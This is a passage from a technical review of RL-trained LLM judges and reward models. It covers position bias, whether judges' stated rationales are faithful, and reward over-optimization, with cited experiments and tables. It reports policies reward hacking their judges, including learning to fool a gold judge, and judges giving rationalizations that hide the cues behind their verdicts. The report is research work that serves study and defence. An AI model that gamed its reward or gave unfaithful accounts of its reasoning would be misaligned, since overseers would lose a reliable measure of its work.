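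| Judge | PPE: reversals or ties | PPE: right in both orders | JudgeBench: accuracy, original / swapped order | JudgeBench: reversals or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B, pairwise | 44.1% | 30.2% | 67.4% / 42.3% | 37.4% |
| J1 8B, single random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 48.3% / 59.4% | 32.9% |
| J1 8B, both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 63.1% / 51.4% | 27.7% |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 52.3% / 64.6% | 26.0% |
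| J1 70B, both orders | 21.9% | 61.2% | 68.9% / 72.6% | 20.6% |
| Untrained 8B, pointwise | 25.1% | 42.9% | – | 26.9% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 9.4% | 53.8% | – | 8.0% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 13.7% | 65.0% | – | 16.6% |

On PPE, RL with each pair shown in a single random order cut reversals by about seven points. It also raised accuracy in a given order from about 54% to 58%, so better judgment could explain the drop in reversals. Showing each pair in both orders made no further difference on PPE, as expected if random order had already removed any reward for choosing by position. The consistency reward cut reversals by another eight points, or roughly 1,000 pairs, but accuracy in a given order stayed at about 58%, so better judgment is unlikely to explain this second drop.

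On JudgeBench, the untrained model and the both-order version did much better in the original order, while the single-order and consistency versions did much better in the swapped order. If RL steadily strengthened the starting model's position bias, all the trained versions would also have done better in the original order. The switching fits a reward that doesn't consistently favor either position, so any remaining bias depends on the details of the run. The set is small, though, and the fall in reversals from 27.7% to 26.0% is a difference of six pairs.

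Nearly equal accuracy in the two orders, as on PPE, doesn't prove that a judge ignores position. If the better answers are split evenly between the slots, a judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% in both orders.

A low reversal rate can mislead too. EvalPlanner, an earlier 8-billion-parameter judge trained on the same pairs with DPO, reversed on only 25.7% of PPE pairs, fewer than any pairwise version of J1 of that size. But it was right in both orders on only 37.3% of pairs and wrong in both on about 37%. The J1 version with the consistency reward was wrong in both orders on about 27%.

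### A lean that RL largely corrected

The position bias reversed direction between one stage of training and the next in *Writing-Zero*, where Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare pieces of creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They first had Claude-3.5-Sonnet write sample judgments, and noticed that it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. To exclude this bias from the training set, they kept a pair only if Claude had chosen correctly in both orders. That left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples balanced evenly between the two orders.

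After fine-tuning on these examples, the judge favoured the second text. Neither the balanced data nor imitation of Claude's own order bias explains this, and Jia and colleagues don't identify the cause. They then trained the judge with GRPO on order-balanced pairs, and the rate at which it chose the first text moved gradually towards 50%.

The choice of pairs may have helped RL correct the judge's position bias. Jia and colleagues had selected pairs whose two texts received very different scores from a classifier, and on such pairs a judge that favors one position is more likely to lose reward.

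The average settled near 50%, but the rate still swung from batch to batch. To steady it, the researchers gave more weight to correct verdicts for the slot the judge chose less often in a batch. Suppose a batch has 64 verdicts, 24 for the first text and 40 for the second. The method multiplies the advantage of a correct choice of the first text by 40/32, or 1.25, and that of a correct choice of the second by 24/32, or 0.75. The swings were visibly smaller with this weighting. Even with a rate of 50% across a batch, a judge could still reverse many verdicts when the texts are swapped, because it could favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

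### Comparing both orders within one update

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, link them with a method called Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO. It works as follows:

1. Write two prompts for each pair, one in each order. The correct verdict is A in one and B in the other.
2. Sample 16 outputs from each prompt and reward the correct verdicts, with a smaller reward or penalty for formatting.
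3. Compute two advantages for every output, one relative to the 16 outputs in the same order and one relative to all 32.
4. Add the two advantages and update the judge on the prompt that produced the output.

Suppose a judge produces 16 outputs for each order and picks the first answer in 12 of them, whichever answer is there. It is right 12 times when the better answer comes first and 4 times when it comes second. Leaving formatting aside, comparison within each order gives a correct verdict +0.58 when the better answer is first and +1.73 when it is second. Comparison with the pool of all 32 outputs adds +1 to both, for totals of +1.58 and +2.73.

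Pooling the verdicts from both orders matters most when the judge always picks the first answer. All 16 verdicts are then right in one order, and all 16 are wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO compares verdicts only within an order, so the pair provides no training signal. With pooling, the right verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, so always picking the same slot is penalized in one of the two orders.

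Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and reading-comprehension problems. They tested it on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. "Accuracy" here means choosing the right answer in both orders, and "consistency" means choosing the same answer in both.

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
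|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting judge) | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 68.3% | 38.8% | 69.7% |
| GRPO, balanced order | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, each pair in both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Pooled advantage only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

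Plain GRPO with balanced order made the judge more consistent, and EIS-GRPO improved it further without extra training time. The pooled advantage alone had almost no effect. The paper says this is because good outputs in the order where the judge does badly look only average beside outputs from the other order. In its worked example, such an output gets an advantage of +0.29 from the pool alone and +2.02 once the within-order comparison is added.

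Most of the accuracy gain comes from consistency, because EIS-GRPO mainly taught the judge to stop choosing answers by their position. On JudgeBench, the starting judge was right on about 71% of the pairs where it chose the same answer in both orders, and the EIS-GRPO judge was right on about 70%. If each inconsistent pair contributes one correct verdict, accuracy in a single order rose only from about 65% to 66%.

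Supervised fine-tuning made order effects worse, even though its training data were balanced too. The supervised and DPO versions learned from reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the comparison changes both the source of the reasoning and the training objective. But Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with human labels in *ConsistRM*, where they trained Qwen3 models on the HelpSteer3 data. On JudgeBench, the 4-billion-parameter model judged 50.0% of pairs correctly in both orders before training, 43.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.1% after RL. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.3%, 51.7% and 55.4%.

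Plain RL raised the smaller model's both-order accuracy only slightly, from 59.9% to 61.3% averaged over JudgeBench and RewardBench. A version that dropped the human labels reached 65.2%. It instead rewarded the judge for agreeing with its own current and past verdicts and for writing critiques that agreed with one another.

### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge avoids order effects by design, but it can give both answers the same score. J1's 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge tied on 9.4% of PPE pairs. It was right on 53.8% of pairs, while the best pairwise version of that size was right in both orders on 43.9%.

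This comparison makes the pointwise judge look better than it is, because the both-order standard counts every reversal by the pairwise judge as an error. If ties were broken at random, the pointwise judge's accuracy would be about 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's accuracy in one order. The pointwise format removes dependence on order but doesn't make the judge noticeably better at recognising quality.

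Averaging 32 sampled scores breaks most ties and raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy to 60.7%. The 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, slightly above the 73.7% that the pairwise judge reached with a majority vote over 32 samples. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, averaging raised the larger pointwise judge's accuracy from 50.6% to 65.1%.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges scored answers against a rubric, their scores also depended on the order in which the prompt listed the rubric's contents. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge by the study's main test, using one fixed order instead of a balanced set of orders changed the top-ranked answer on 21 to 38% of prompts.

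### Why length and formatting are different

In these experiments, RL on order-balanced data reduced order effects, though plain RL sometimes reduced them only slightly. A reward that linked the two orders reduced them more. This is good evidence that verdict-based RL doesn't inevitably amplify a bias the judge already has.

A judge's consistency when the answers are swapped is weak evidence about whether it favours length, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%. Shuffling the answers breaks the link between position and the label, but labels that favour longer answers still do so after shuffling, and a verdict-only reward still rewards the judge for choosing them. The same applies to headings and bold text.

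Position could still serve as the quirk in a simpler version of the planted-quirk experiment. Putting the preferred answer first in 60% of the training pairs requires no rewriting and leaves every answer's quality unchanged. A standard classifier doesn't take the order as input, so the experiment would need a pairwise model trained with log loss, such as GRAM.

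## Audits of the reasons judges give

An RL-trained judge writes out its reasons, so researchers can check those as well as its verdicts. Lai and colleagues introduce R-Align, their method for training judges, with an example in which a user froze during a presentation. One reply sympathises and lists three things that might help. The other explains the role of the amygdala in public speaking anxiety and recommends more practice. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan than a dense paragraph. The reference judgment picks the same reply for its empathy.

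A verdict-only reward gives the judge full credit here. If the bullet points decided the verdict, the judge might pick the cold reply when that reply is the one formatted as a list. If they didn't, only the judge's explanation is wrong. An audit of written reasons counts both cases as failures, although only the first would mislead a policy.

### Checking a rationale against a reference

Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3-Pro write a reference rationale for every pair. In HelpSteer3, human annotators had explained their choices, and Gemini merged three reviews into one. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference (a set of human choices between chat answers) supply only a label, so Gemini was given the label and wrote an explanation of why the preferred answer was better.

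Gemini then compared each judge's rationale with the reference:

1. Identify the factors that decided the comparison in the reference, such as a factual error or a missed instruction.
2. Look for those factors in the judge's rationale. A vague remark, for instance that one answer is more detailed, isn't enough.
3. Mark the rationale correct or incorrect.

Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check:

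spurious correctness = (correct verdicts with a failed rationale) / (correct verdicts)

A stricter score than accuracy, the fidelity score, counts a pair only if both the verdict and the rationale are right:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

A judge with 75% accuracy and 40% spurious correctness has a fidelity score of 45%.

To test Gemini's check, people repeated it on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 when measured against theirs (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The agreement is good, but the sample is small and comes from one judge.

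### Reasons before and after verdict-only training

Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models as judges on preference pairs from Skywork, HelpSteer3 and sets of code and maths problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. They trained a second version of each judge with R-Align, which gave the reward only if the rationale also passed the check. Each cell below gives accuracy, then spurious correctness.

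| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% / 40.0% | 87.9% / 20.1% | 65.2% / 36.9% |
| 14B, verdict-only reward | 75.5% / 46.9% | 88.1% / 29.0% | 65.7% / 45.7% |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% / 29.2% | 92.0% / 14.6% | 65.7% / 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% / 45.8% | 82.7% / 24.6% | 62.2% / 45.2% |
| 8B, verdict-only reward | 72.9% / 44.6% | 89.2% / 25.9% | 63.7% / 47.4% |
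| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% / 34.6% | 89.8% / 21.7% | 63.6% / 34.9% |

Verdict-only training made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate on all three benchmarks but made its reasons clearly worse. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose by 1.4 points while its fidelity score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The strongest result comes from this judge alone. The 8-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness barely changed, falling by about a point on HelpSteer3 and rising by one to two points on the other benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its fidelity score rose from 62.4% to 66.1% because its accuracy improved so much.

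Later work found a larger effect at the smaller size. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) first taught a Qwen3-8B judge to list the differences between two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, and decide by the material ones. Length and formatting counted as immaterial unless the user had asked for them. Verdict-only RL then raised the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs from 74.5% to 75.1%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 10.8% to 22.5%. RL thus undid much of the earlier training in sound reasoning, though the rate stayed below the 27.6% of a judge only prompted to use the same format. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the R-Align experiment had no such training to undo, which may be why its reasons hardly changed.

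Chen and colleagues also report that after verdict-only RL, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where some wrong answers have the more elaborate style. One would expect this pattern if the judge had come to rely more on style. But the fall is small, and the overall RM-Bench score doesn't separate the pairs with misleading style from the rest.

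Both of these experiments used references written by a language model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses annotators' reasons instead. GPT-5 split their comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into checklists of about four specific points each, and another model measured how much of each checklist a judge's reasons covered. Verdict-only RL reduced coverage from 25.1% to 21.1%. On 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators, coverage fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The decline therefore doesn't depend on having a model write the reference. Using a different model to measure coverage hardly changed the scores.

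The flaw that increased most was one-sided praise, where the judge commends one answer without comparing it with the other. It rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of the reasons. Reasons that concerned only format, length or tone increased less. Much of the decline in the reasons' quality therefore comes from judges that stop comparing the answers or citing evidence, and only part of it looks like increasing reliance on label quirks. The RightDiff judge's reasons also became less detailed, listing 2.5 differences per pair after verdict-only RL, compared with 3.2 before. A shorter rationale is more likely to omit the decisive point and fail the check, whatever drove the verdict.

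### Correct labels and poor critiques

Rewarding only the final answer works well in mathematics, where a model rarely reaches the right answer through bad working. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes the difference between maths and pairwise judging to the number of possible answers. A maths problem has countless wrong answers, so a right one is good evidence of sound reasoning. A pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts and is right half the time by guessing. A judge that checks carefully therefore gets little more reward than one that relies on a superficial cue that usually gives the same verdict.

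The researchers compared results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with judgments on HelpSteer3. They counted a judge's critique as poor if its main points differed too much from the human annotators' points. In one example, a judge found two answers about the causes of the French Revolution factually correct and picked the better-structured one. The human annotator preferred the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors.

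Right answers with invalid working were very rare on the maths problems. On HelpSteer3, 44.2% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge came with poor critiques, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude and Gemini are prompted judges, so a judge can reach right verdicts with poor reasons without RL on preference labels. The RM-R1 judge is also much smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its training from that of its size. In the R-Align audit, too, larger and more capable models generally had lower spurious correctness. Two 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges with different starting models had rates of 32.9% and 50.7% on HelpSteer3, so the starting model matters a great deal.

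The researchers also tested whether a model can recognise a poor critique without help. They labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of these labels when it compared the critique's main points with a human's, but with only 36 when it had no human critique. The smaller GPT-5-mini agreed with 42 and 24, respectively. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that the quality of the reference matters.

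To fix this, they gave the judge a bonus when its verdict was right and its main points matched the human critique. For pairs without a human critique, a second model learned to predict the bonus. This raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 71.3% to 73.8%. The judge also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a version trained only on verdicts. The verdict-only judge relied more on general praise, such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the judge trained with the bonus more often used words like "incorrect" and "unusable". There is no count for the judge before training, so we can't tell how much of the difference arose because verdict-only RL made the critiques more uniform.

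A judge can also exploit a reward for critiques. When the bonus depended on how many of the human's points the judge covered, the judge learned to produce many criticisms. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked better, but after long training the judge began repeating the same criticism, so the researchers added a check for repetition.

### Effects on the policy

If unsound reasons reflect unsound verdicts, a policy trained on those verdicts should perform worse. Lai and colleagues tested this by using different judges to train a Qwen3-8B policy. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer was longer than the other by more than a set margin, which ranged from 60% for short answers to 40% for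 long ones. Padding could therefore raise the reward only up to that limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far a policy would exploit a judge's preference for length.

Two of the judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks. But RRM-32B, which had been trained with verdict-only RL, had higher spurious correctness, at 59.0% on HelpSteer3 compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Policies trained on each judge's verdicts both earned steadily more reward during training. The policy trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the average score of the policy trained on RRM-32B's verdicts collapsed.

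This shows that a judge can be accurate on a benchmark and still have a serious weakness. That weakness may not be unsound reasoning, because the two judges also differ in size, starting model and training. For example, the smaller judge from the same family as RRM-32B had large order effects, which might also harm a policy.

Lai and colleagues then correlated the judges' benchmark scores with the average performance of the policies trained with those judges. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.947 for the fidelity score and 0.366 for accuracy. On the other benchmarks, the correlations were above 0.92 for the fidelity score and below 0.39 for accuracy.

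These correlations are based on seven judges, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. Its accuracy is slightly above average, but its fidelity score and its policy's performance are the lowest of the seven. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy on HelpSteer3. Fidelity still has the higher correlation, but most of the gap between the two measures comes from RRM-32B.

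| Judge that trained the policy | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | – | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only reward | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict-only reward | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
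| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

The table also allows a more direct test of whether worse reasons harm the policy. Verdict-only training made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons worse on every benchmark, yet the policy trained with that judge scored 0.3 points higher than the policy trained with the untrained judge. At the smaller size, the judge's reasons hardly changed and the policy scored 0.5 points lower. Differences this small could be noise, but they give no sign of harm from the worse reasons.

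R-Align's benefit is clearer. Policies trained with its judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than those trained with verdict-only judges. Training uses only the judges' verdicts, so R-Align must have changed the verdicts as well as the reasons. The gains were uneven. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the R-Align policy scored 64.2 on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 58.3 for the verdict-only policy, but it did worse on a test of precise instruction following (26.9 against 30.3).

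Rewarding judges for their reasons also helped in two other experiments. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the policy trained with such a judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that language models grade, while the policy trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts scored 62.0%. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the policy whose judge had learned from human critiques won 52.3% of comparisons against the policy whose judge had learned only from verdicts, and lost 39.4%. It also wrote shorter answers.

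But rewarding reasons removes a bad incentive and also gives the judge more information. The judge can learn what to look for from a reference that identifies a factual error, while a label shows only which answer won. That extra information could explain the better policies even if the verdict-only judges had learned no quirks.

An outside test of the smaller R-Align judge was less favourable. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Justification* that it scored 72.8% on RM-Bench. A Qwen3-8B judge that they trained only on verdicts, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, scored 73.5%, though it used about 12,000 pairs to R-Align's 109,000. The training methods and data differ too much for a clean comparison, but sounder reasons brought no obvious advantage on a benchmark where style can mislead judges.

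### Whose reasons count as sound

Spurious correctness depends on the reference, and in the R-Align audit Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the references and graded the rationales. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any judge on all three benchmarks. On PPE-Preference, it agreed with 62.7% of the labels, fewer than the untrained Qwen3-14B, but only 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. Some of that advantage probably comes from Gemini's grading favoring explanations like its own.

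A rationale can also be valid without matching the reference. If one answer is both more accurate and easier to follow, a judge that mentions only clarity would fail against a reference that mentions only accuracy. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it matters little in practice, because strong models from several companies have low rates. Sun and colleagues take it more seriously and score a rationale without a reference, by checking whether its claims are true, whether it covers the important differences and whether it supports the verdict. Language models also make these checks, so their biases can still affect the scores.

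The references can hide quirks in the labels. Where a dataset supplied only labels, Gemini was instructed to defend the labelled answer, put accuracy and instruction following first, and cite tone, brevity or formatting only if nothing more important separated the answers. If a labeller chose an answer because it was longer, Gemini would probably find some merit in its content and give that as the reason. A judge that also chose the answer for its length would then fail the check if it said so, but could pass if it wrote about content instead.

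### Whether the stated reason drove the verdict

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for a judge's tendency to write persuasive reasons that cite features with no causal role in its decision.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured how often prompted judges mention a cue that influenced their verdicts. They added a false label to each of two answers, such as a note that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the shift was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the labels either. *The Silent Judge*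 (2025) had found the same omission in a smaller set of tests.

Some judges mentioned the labels, but not always when the labels affected their choices. Qwen3-235B referred to the writer's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, although swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. When it judged creative writing, labels describing the writers as educated or uneducated shifted its choices by 74 points, but it mentioned them only 13% of the time. An auditor relying on the explanations would have focused on the ethnicity labels, which had much less effect.

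These results may not carry over fully to RL-trained judges. The prompt in this study put the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. An RL-trained judge reasons first, so its reasoning can affect its verdict. Even then, the verdict may not follow from the reasoning. A judge that the Qwen team rewarded only for matching human reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

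Sun and colleagues tested one part of this link by editing an important detail in one of the answers and checking whether the judge's rationale changed to match. Their training raised the share of rationales that did so from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen judge. This shows that the rationales respond to evidence in the answers but, as they point out, doesn't establish that the rationales describe how the model reached its decision.

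A faithful test for label quirks would change only the quirk, as flip-rate tests do. Their results suggest the opposite: in the matched comparison, the RL-trained judge flipped less often than it had before training. Both findings can be true, because a judge can become harder to sway while its explanations become vaguer.

Researchers also can't use the audits to compare RL-trained judges with classifiers, because classifiers write no reasons. They could instead compare policies trained on each kind of judge, but Lai and colleagues trained theirs only on judges that write reasons.

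## What policies learn when trained against each kind

A policy trained on slightly biased scores can end up far more biased than the judge, so comparing policies trained on each kind of judge also shows whether a bias grows during training.

### How a small bias grows

Take the earlier classifier that learned a 60% preference for length exactly and so adds 0.405 to the score of a long answer. Suppose all of a policy's drafts are equally good and half of them are long. If the policy trains with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result takes the same form as it did for the judge:

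logit(share of long drafts) = logit(starting share) + 0.405 / β

With β = 0.1, the share of long drafts rises from 50% to 98%. A policy that starts with 5% long drafts ends with 75%. Since the classifier reproduces the labels' 60%, the exaggeration comes entirely from the policy's training.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for agreement with the user. It assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy trained to the optimum. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, training makes the policy more agreeable if the starting policy's more agreeable drafts tend to score higher. The direction of change therefore depends on the covariance between agreement and score, as in the Price equation. The paper concludes that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't remove it.

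A small bonus can also matter when drafts differ in quality. Suppose there are equal numbers of short and long drafts, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for short drafts and 0.405 for long ones. Long drafts then make up 58% of the drafts that score 1, 67% of those that score 2 and 82% of those that score 4. Training that selects more strongly for high scores therefore selects more strongly for length as well as quality.

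### Early measurements of over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can push a reward model's score before the policy's answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller classifiers with a scalar head on most of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the classifiers and used the large model to grade the policies' answers.

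The large model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and then fell, while the classifiers' own scores kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score followed

d(a − c log d) for reinforcement learning

d(a − c d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest

The constant a describes the early gain and c describes how quickly it reverses. Both differ between the two methods. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it on a run with 60,000.

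Larger classifiers and more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. The researchers didn't find an explicit law for the number of labels, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

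Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If a classifier's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score brings on average

(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

points of quality. With a quarter as much variance in the noise as in quality, that is 0.8 of a point, so quality improves more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to policies moving beyond the kinds of answers the classifier had trained on. Their example is a classifier that learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra words have stopped helping.

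In some experiments, policies trained against judges that had learned from preference labels wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the reward that policies gained from this kind of training, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement.

One limitation of the gold-model design for studying label quirks is that it measures how much a classifier differs from its labeller, but not how much the labeller differs from what people actually want.

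### The gold-judge study

Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used the same design in March 2026 to compare judges that reason with judges that don't. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, on a 0–9 scale. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then went through RL, while the non-reasoning judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to output a score immediately.

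The policies trained against these judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that assigned 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 gave a reward of 7.4. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most earned close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The researchers tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge, and none prevented the fall.

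Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also approached the maximum score from their own judges, but their gold scores kept rising. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reduced the severity of the hacking but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues trained more judges to find out what made the difference. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

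| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.82 | Fell as hacking set in |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with grading criteria written by the gold judge | 89.72 | Fell in a similar way |
| Reasoning, 4B, RL only | 85.10 | Stayed low, with similar hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, RL only | 85.99 | Stayed low, with similar hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then RL | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
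| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then RL | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge doesn't predict how policies trained against it turn out. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained by RL alone agreed with the gold judge about as often as the 4-billion-parameter judge that had also imitated the gold judge's reasoning, yet their policies turned out very differently. The 14-billion-parameter judge with grading criteria had the highest agreement in the table, and its policies still hacked it. Agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge will score the unusual answers that a policy reaches after hundreds of steps.

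Written reasoning wasn't enough either, since the RL-only judges also reasoned and protected their policies no better than the non-reasoning judges did. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have made the difference. The RL stage that followed mainly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%, so it contributed little to the successful judges' judgment. The RL-only judges are closer to the kind this comparison is about. The collapse that Lai and colleagues saw under RRM-32B, which had trained on a verdict-only reward, also suggests that such judges don't protect policies well.

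The length of the imitated reasoning also affected the policies. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning that the gold judge had produced at low, medium and high effort. Before scoring, these judges wrote an average of 43 tokens (words or pieces of words), 200 tokens and 982 tokens, respectively. Policies trained on the low-effort judge had more trouble with hacking than those trained on the medium-effort judge, and on average both groups did worse than policies trained on the high-effort judge.

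A smaller experiment used pairwise judges and rewarded each draft by its win rate against the other drafts for the same prompt. The non-reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice on 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Again, only the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge got worse according to the gold judge. Comparing every draft with every other made training about six times slower, so the researchers tried only one starting policy.

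### What "better" means when a policy can fool the gold judge

The gold scores of the successful policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that these policies had learned to fool the gold judge too.

The reasoning judges therefore trained better policies as measured by gold score, but not clearly as measured by the usefulness of the answers, because both groups of policies ended up reward hacking. The gold judge shared the flaws exploited by policies trained on the imitating judges, but not those exploited by policies trained on non-reasoning judges.

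The imitating judges may have copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't test this directly, but an untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge led to only limited gains in gold score, so the success depended on what the judges had learned from the gold judge. If they did copy its blind spots, a high gold score is partly a sign that a judge has learned its labeller's faults, and it would have learned them more through imitation than through RL.

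GPT-4.1 shared the gold judge's weakness. When it compared answers on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak to manipulate a reward model, but warned that more capable ones might learn to.

Weaknesses that judges share also limit a common way of detecting reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a policy throughout training with its own judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a widening gap between their scores as the sign of hacking. A constant bias in either judge can't produce or hide a widening gap. But if the policy learns something that both judges wrongly reward, both scores rise and the gap may not widen.

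The study also leaves much of the comparison with classifiers open:

- The non-reasoning judges are language models that output a digit, with no scalar head, so a standard classifier might behave differently under optimisation.
- The main runs use 0–9 scores and a squared-error reward, so they don't test a verdict-only reward. The pairwise reasoning judge did train on a reward of 1 or 0, but only after imitating the gold judge.
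- Liu and colleagues don't trace the hacking of the non-reasoning judges to length, formatting or any other quirk in the gold judge's labels. The policies could have exploited errors that have nothing to do with the labels.

### Planting a known bias in the reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made hacking traceable by adding a bias of their own:

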